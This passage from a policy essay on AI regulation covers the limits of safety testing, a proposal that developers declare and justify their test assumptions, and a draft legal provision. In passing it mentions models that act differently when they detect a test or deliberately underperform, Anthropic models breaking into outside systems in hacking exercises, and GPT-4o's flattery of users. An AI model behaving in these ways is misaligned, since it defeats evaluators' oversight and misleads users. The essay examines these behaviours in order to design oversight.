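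More testing can't prove that a failure is absent either. A model with a 0.3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without failing (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers who see no failures still can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures a day. Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

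### Stating what a test assumes

Since no test can prove safety on its own, a law could require developers to say what else must be true for a good result to be reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart propose this in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

They point out that evaluators rarely test a dangerous act itself. Nobody asks a model to help build a working biological weapon and then checks the weapon. Evaluators give the model a safer substitute, such as questions about laboratory methods, and treat failure as a sign that the model isn't dangerous. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this reasoning depends on three main assumptions about an existing model:

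- Evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one.
- Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities, and the model isn't deliberately doing badly.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. A model might fail a written quiz on laboratory methods but still spot the mistake in a photograph of someone's failed experiment. The quiz result would then be accurate but a poor measure of the danger.

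Predicting what future models can do requires further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to act. Developers often watch for an ability they expect to come before a dangerous one, but if both appear in the same training run, developers get no warning.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outside experts would then review the justifications. This could have helped with the hacking exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, because Anthropic would have had to state and justify its mistaken assumption that the models had no internet access.

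The proposal would also require development to stop if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't be justified today. They are more optimistic about misuse, because evaluators who work with experts may be able to anticipate what criminals would try. For a system acting on its own, they see no way to show that evaluators have thought of everything or brought out its full abilities. A law that followed the proposal strictly would therefore stop much of today's frontier development.

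A legislature that doesn't want an automatic halt could still require the declarations. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests give useful information even when the assumptions behind them are shaky, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption, that no failure is missing from the list, can't be checked completely, but a developer that has to defend it in public has more reason to look for missing failures.

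### Objections to adaptive laws

Critics can fairly say that a duty to look for "serious unlisted risks" is too vague to enforce. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which uses the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. A legislature can reduce the problem by regulating the search instead of its result. An inspector can't easily prove that a developer should have found a particular flaw, but can check who searched, how many hours they spent and what happened to the concerns they raised. A developer could still waste those hours, but it would have to leave a record of doing so.

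Companies may also gain undue influence over whoever updates the list. Khan warns that whichever company has the most expertise can keep influencing an agency that revises its own rules. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company may want such reviews because they also bind its rivals, so its support doesn't show that they would be weak. Khan's remedy is the ordinary American procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and gives reasons. This makes hidden influence harder but takes time, so temporary additions to the list are useful in the meantime.

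Agencies may lack the staff to do any of this. OpenAI's framework would have a federal centre evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the centre's capacity. Making developers wait if the centre is late would protect the public but could hold up harmless models for months. More funding would help with less delay, and the July FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them. Khan also counts only about five frontier labs, and suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. State attorneys general could share the enforcement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), those who opted in could receive developers' reports and seek penalties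 of up to $1 million per violation per day.

An agency that can add categories can usually remove them too, and the companies that pay for tests will press hardest for removals. The law can therefore make removal slower than addition. But the list will then tend to grow, and developers will spend time on tests that no longer find anything. A legislature can reduce that wasted time by letting the agency replace an outdated test quickly while keeping the hazard on the list.

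In the United States, courts may also overturn an agency's additions. For forty years, judges generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose a federal law covered "catastrophic risk" and an official read that term to include mass fraud through thousands of small thefts. A court could reject that reading even if it was reasonable.

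But the court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. A bill's drafters should therefore state that the agency may add hazards, and under what conditions, instead of relying on a broad phrase to cover new ones. Clear conditions also help answer the separate objection that Congress has given away its power to make laws. *Loper Bright* rests on the court's reading of a federal statute, so it doesn't directly limit what California or New York can let their own agencies do.

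### A model provision

The following draft combines several of the designs. The numbers in it are choices that a legislature could reasonably make differently.

1. Before releasing a covered model, and every six months while people use it, the developer must test it for each hazard on the list. The agency publishes accepted methods and replaces any that stop being informative.
2. The developer must spend at least a fifth of its testing hours looking for serious harms that are not on the list. The people who do this must not also run the tests in paragraph 1. They must record their concerns, and a named executive must answer each one in writing before release.
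3. The developer must publish its results, the concerns and answers, and the assumptions behind its tests, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The agency assigns a licensed verifier to review them.
4. A developer that learns of a serious unlisted harm must tell the agency within seven days. Anyone may ask the agency to add a hazard, and it must reply within 90 days.
5. The agency may add a hazard for up to two years, on 30 days' notice, if it publishes credible evidence of serious harm. To keep the hazard longer, or to remove it early, the agency must first take public comments and give reasons. Only the legislature may remove a hazard from the original list.
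6. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury or major financial loss, or lesser harm to many people. It may build up over many incidents.
7. A bad result does not by itself block a release. A separate section says when the government may stop one.

The first example is a listed hazard, help with making a biological weapon. If a developer runs no test, an inspector can prove a violation by asking for the results. If it runs only a quiz, it has to publish its assumption that a model able to help someone build a weapon would pass that quiz. The verifier can reject that assumption, and the agency can stop accepting quizzes without going back to the legislature. If a proper laboratory trial still gives an ambiguous result, as Anthropic's did, the provision makes the ambiguity public but doesn't resolve it. Officials would have to decide under the separate section whether to stop the release.

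GPT-4o's flattery is a good test of how the law would handle a problem that isn't on the list. Under paragraph 2, the testers' feeling that something was off would have been recorded as a written concern, and an OpenAI executive would have had to answer it before the release on 24 April 2025. The executive might have written that the other results were good and released the update anyway. OpenAI would then have had to report the problem to the agency by early May, because it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. If officials had taken two weeks to assemble the evidence, they could have added flattery to the list by mid-June, and every covered developer would then have had to test for it.

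The provision would have worked less well if the testers had noticed nothing. OpenAI would have complied with paragraph 2 by recording that it had searched and found nothing, and the first warning would still have come from users.
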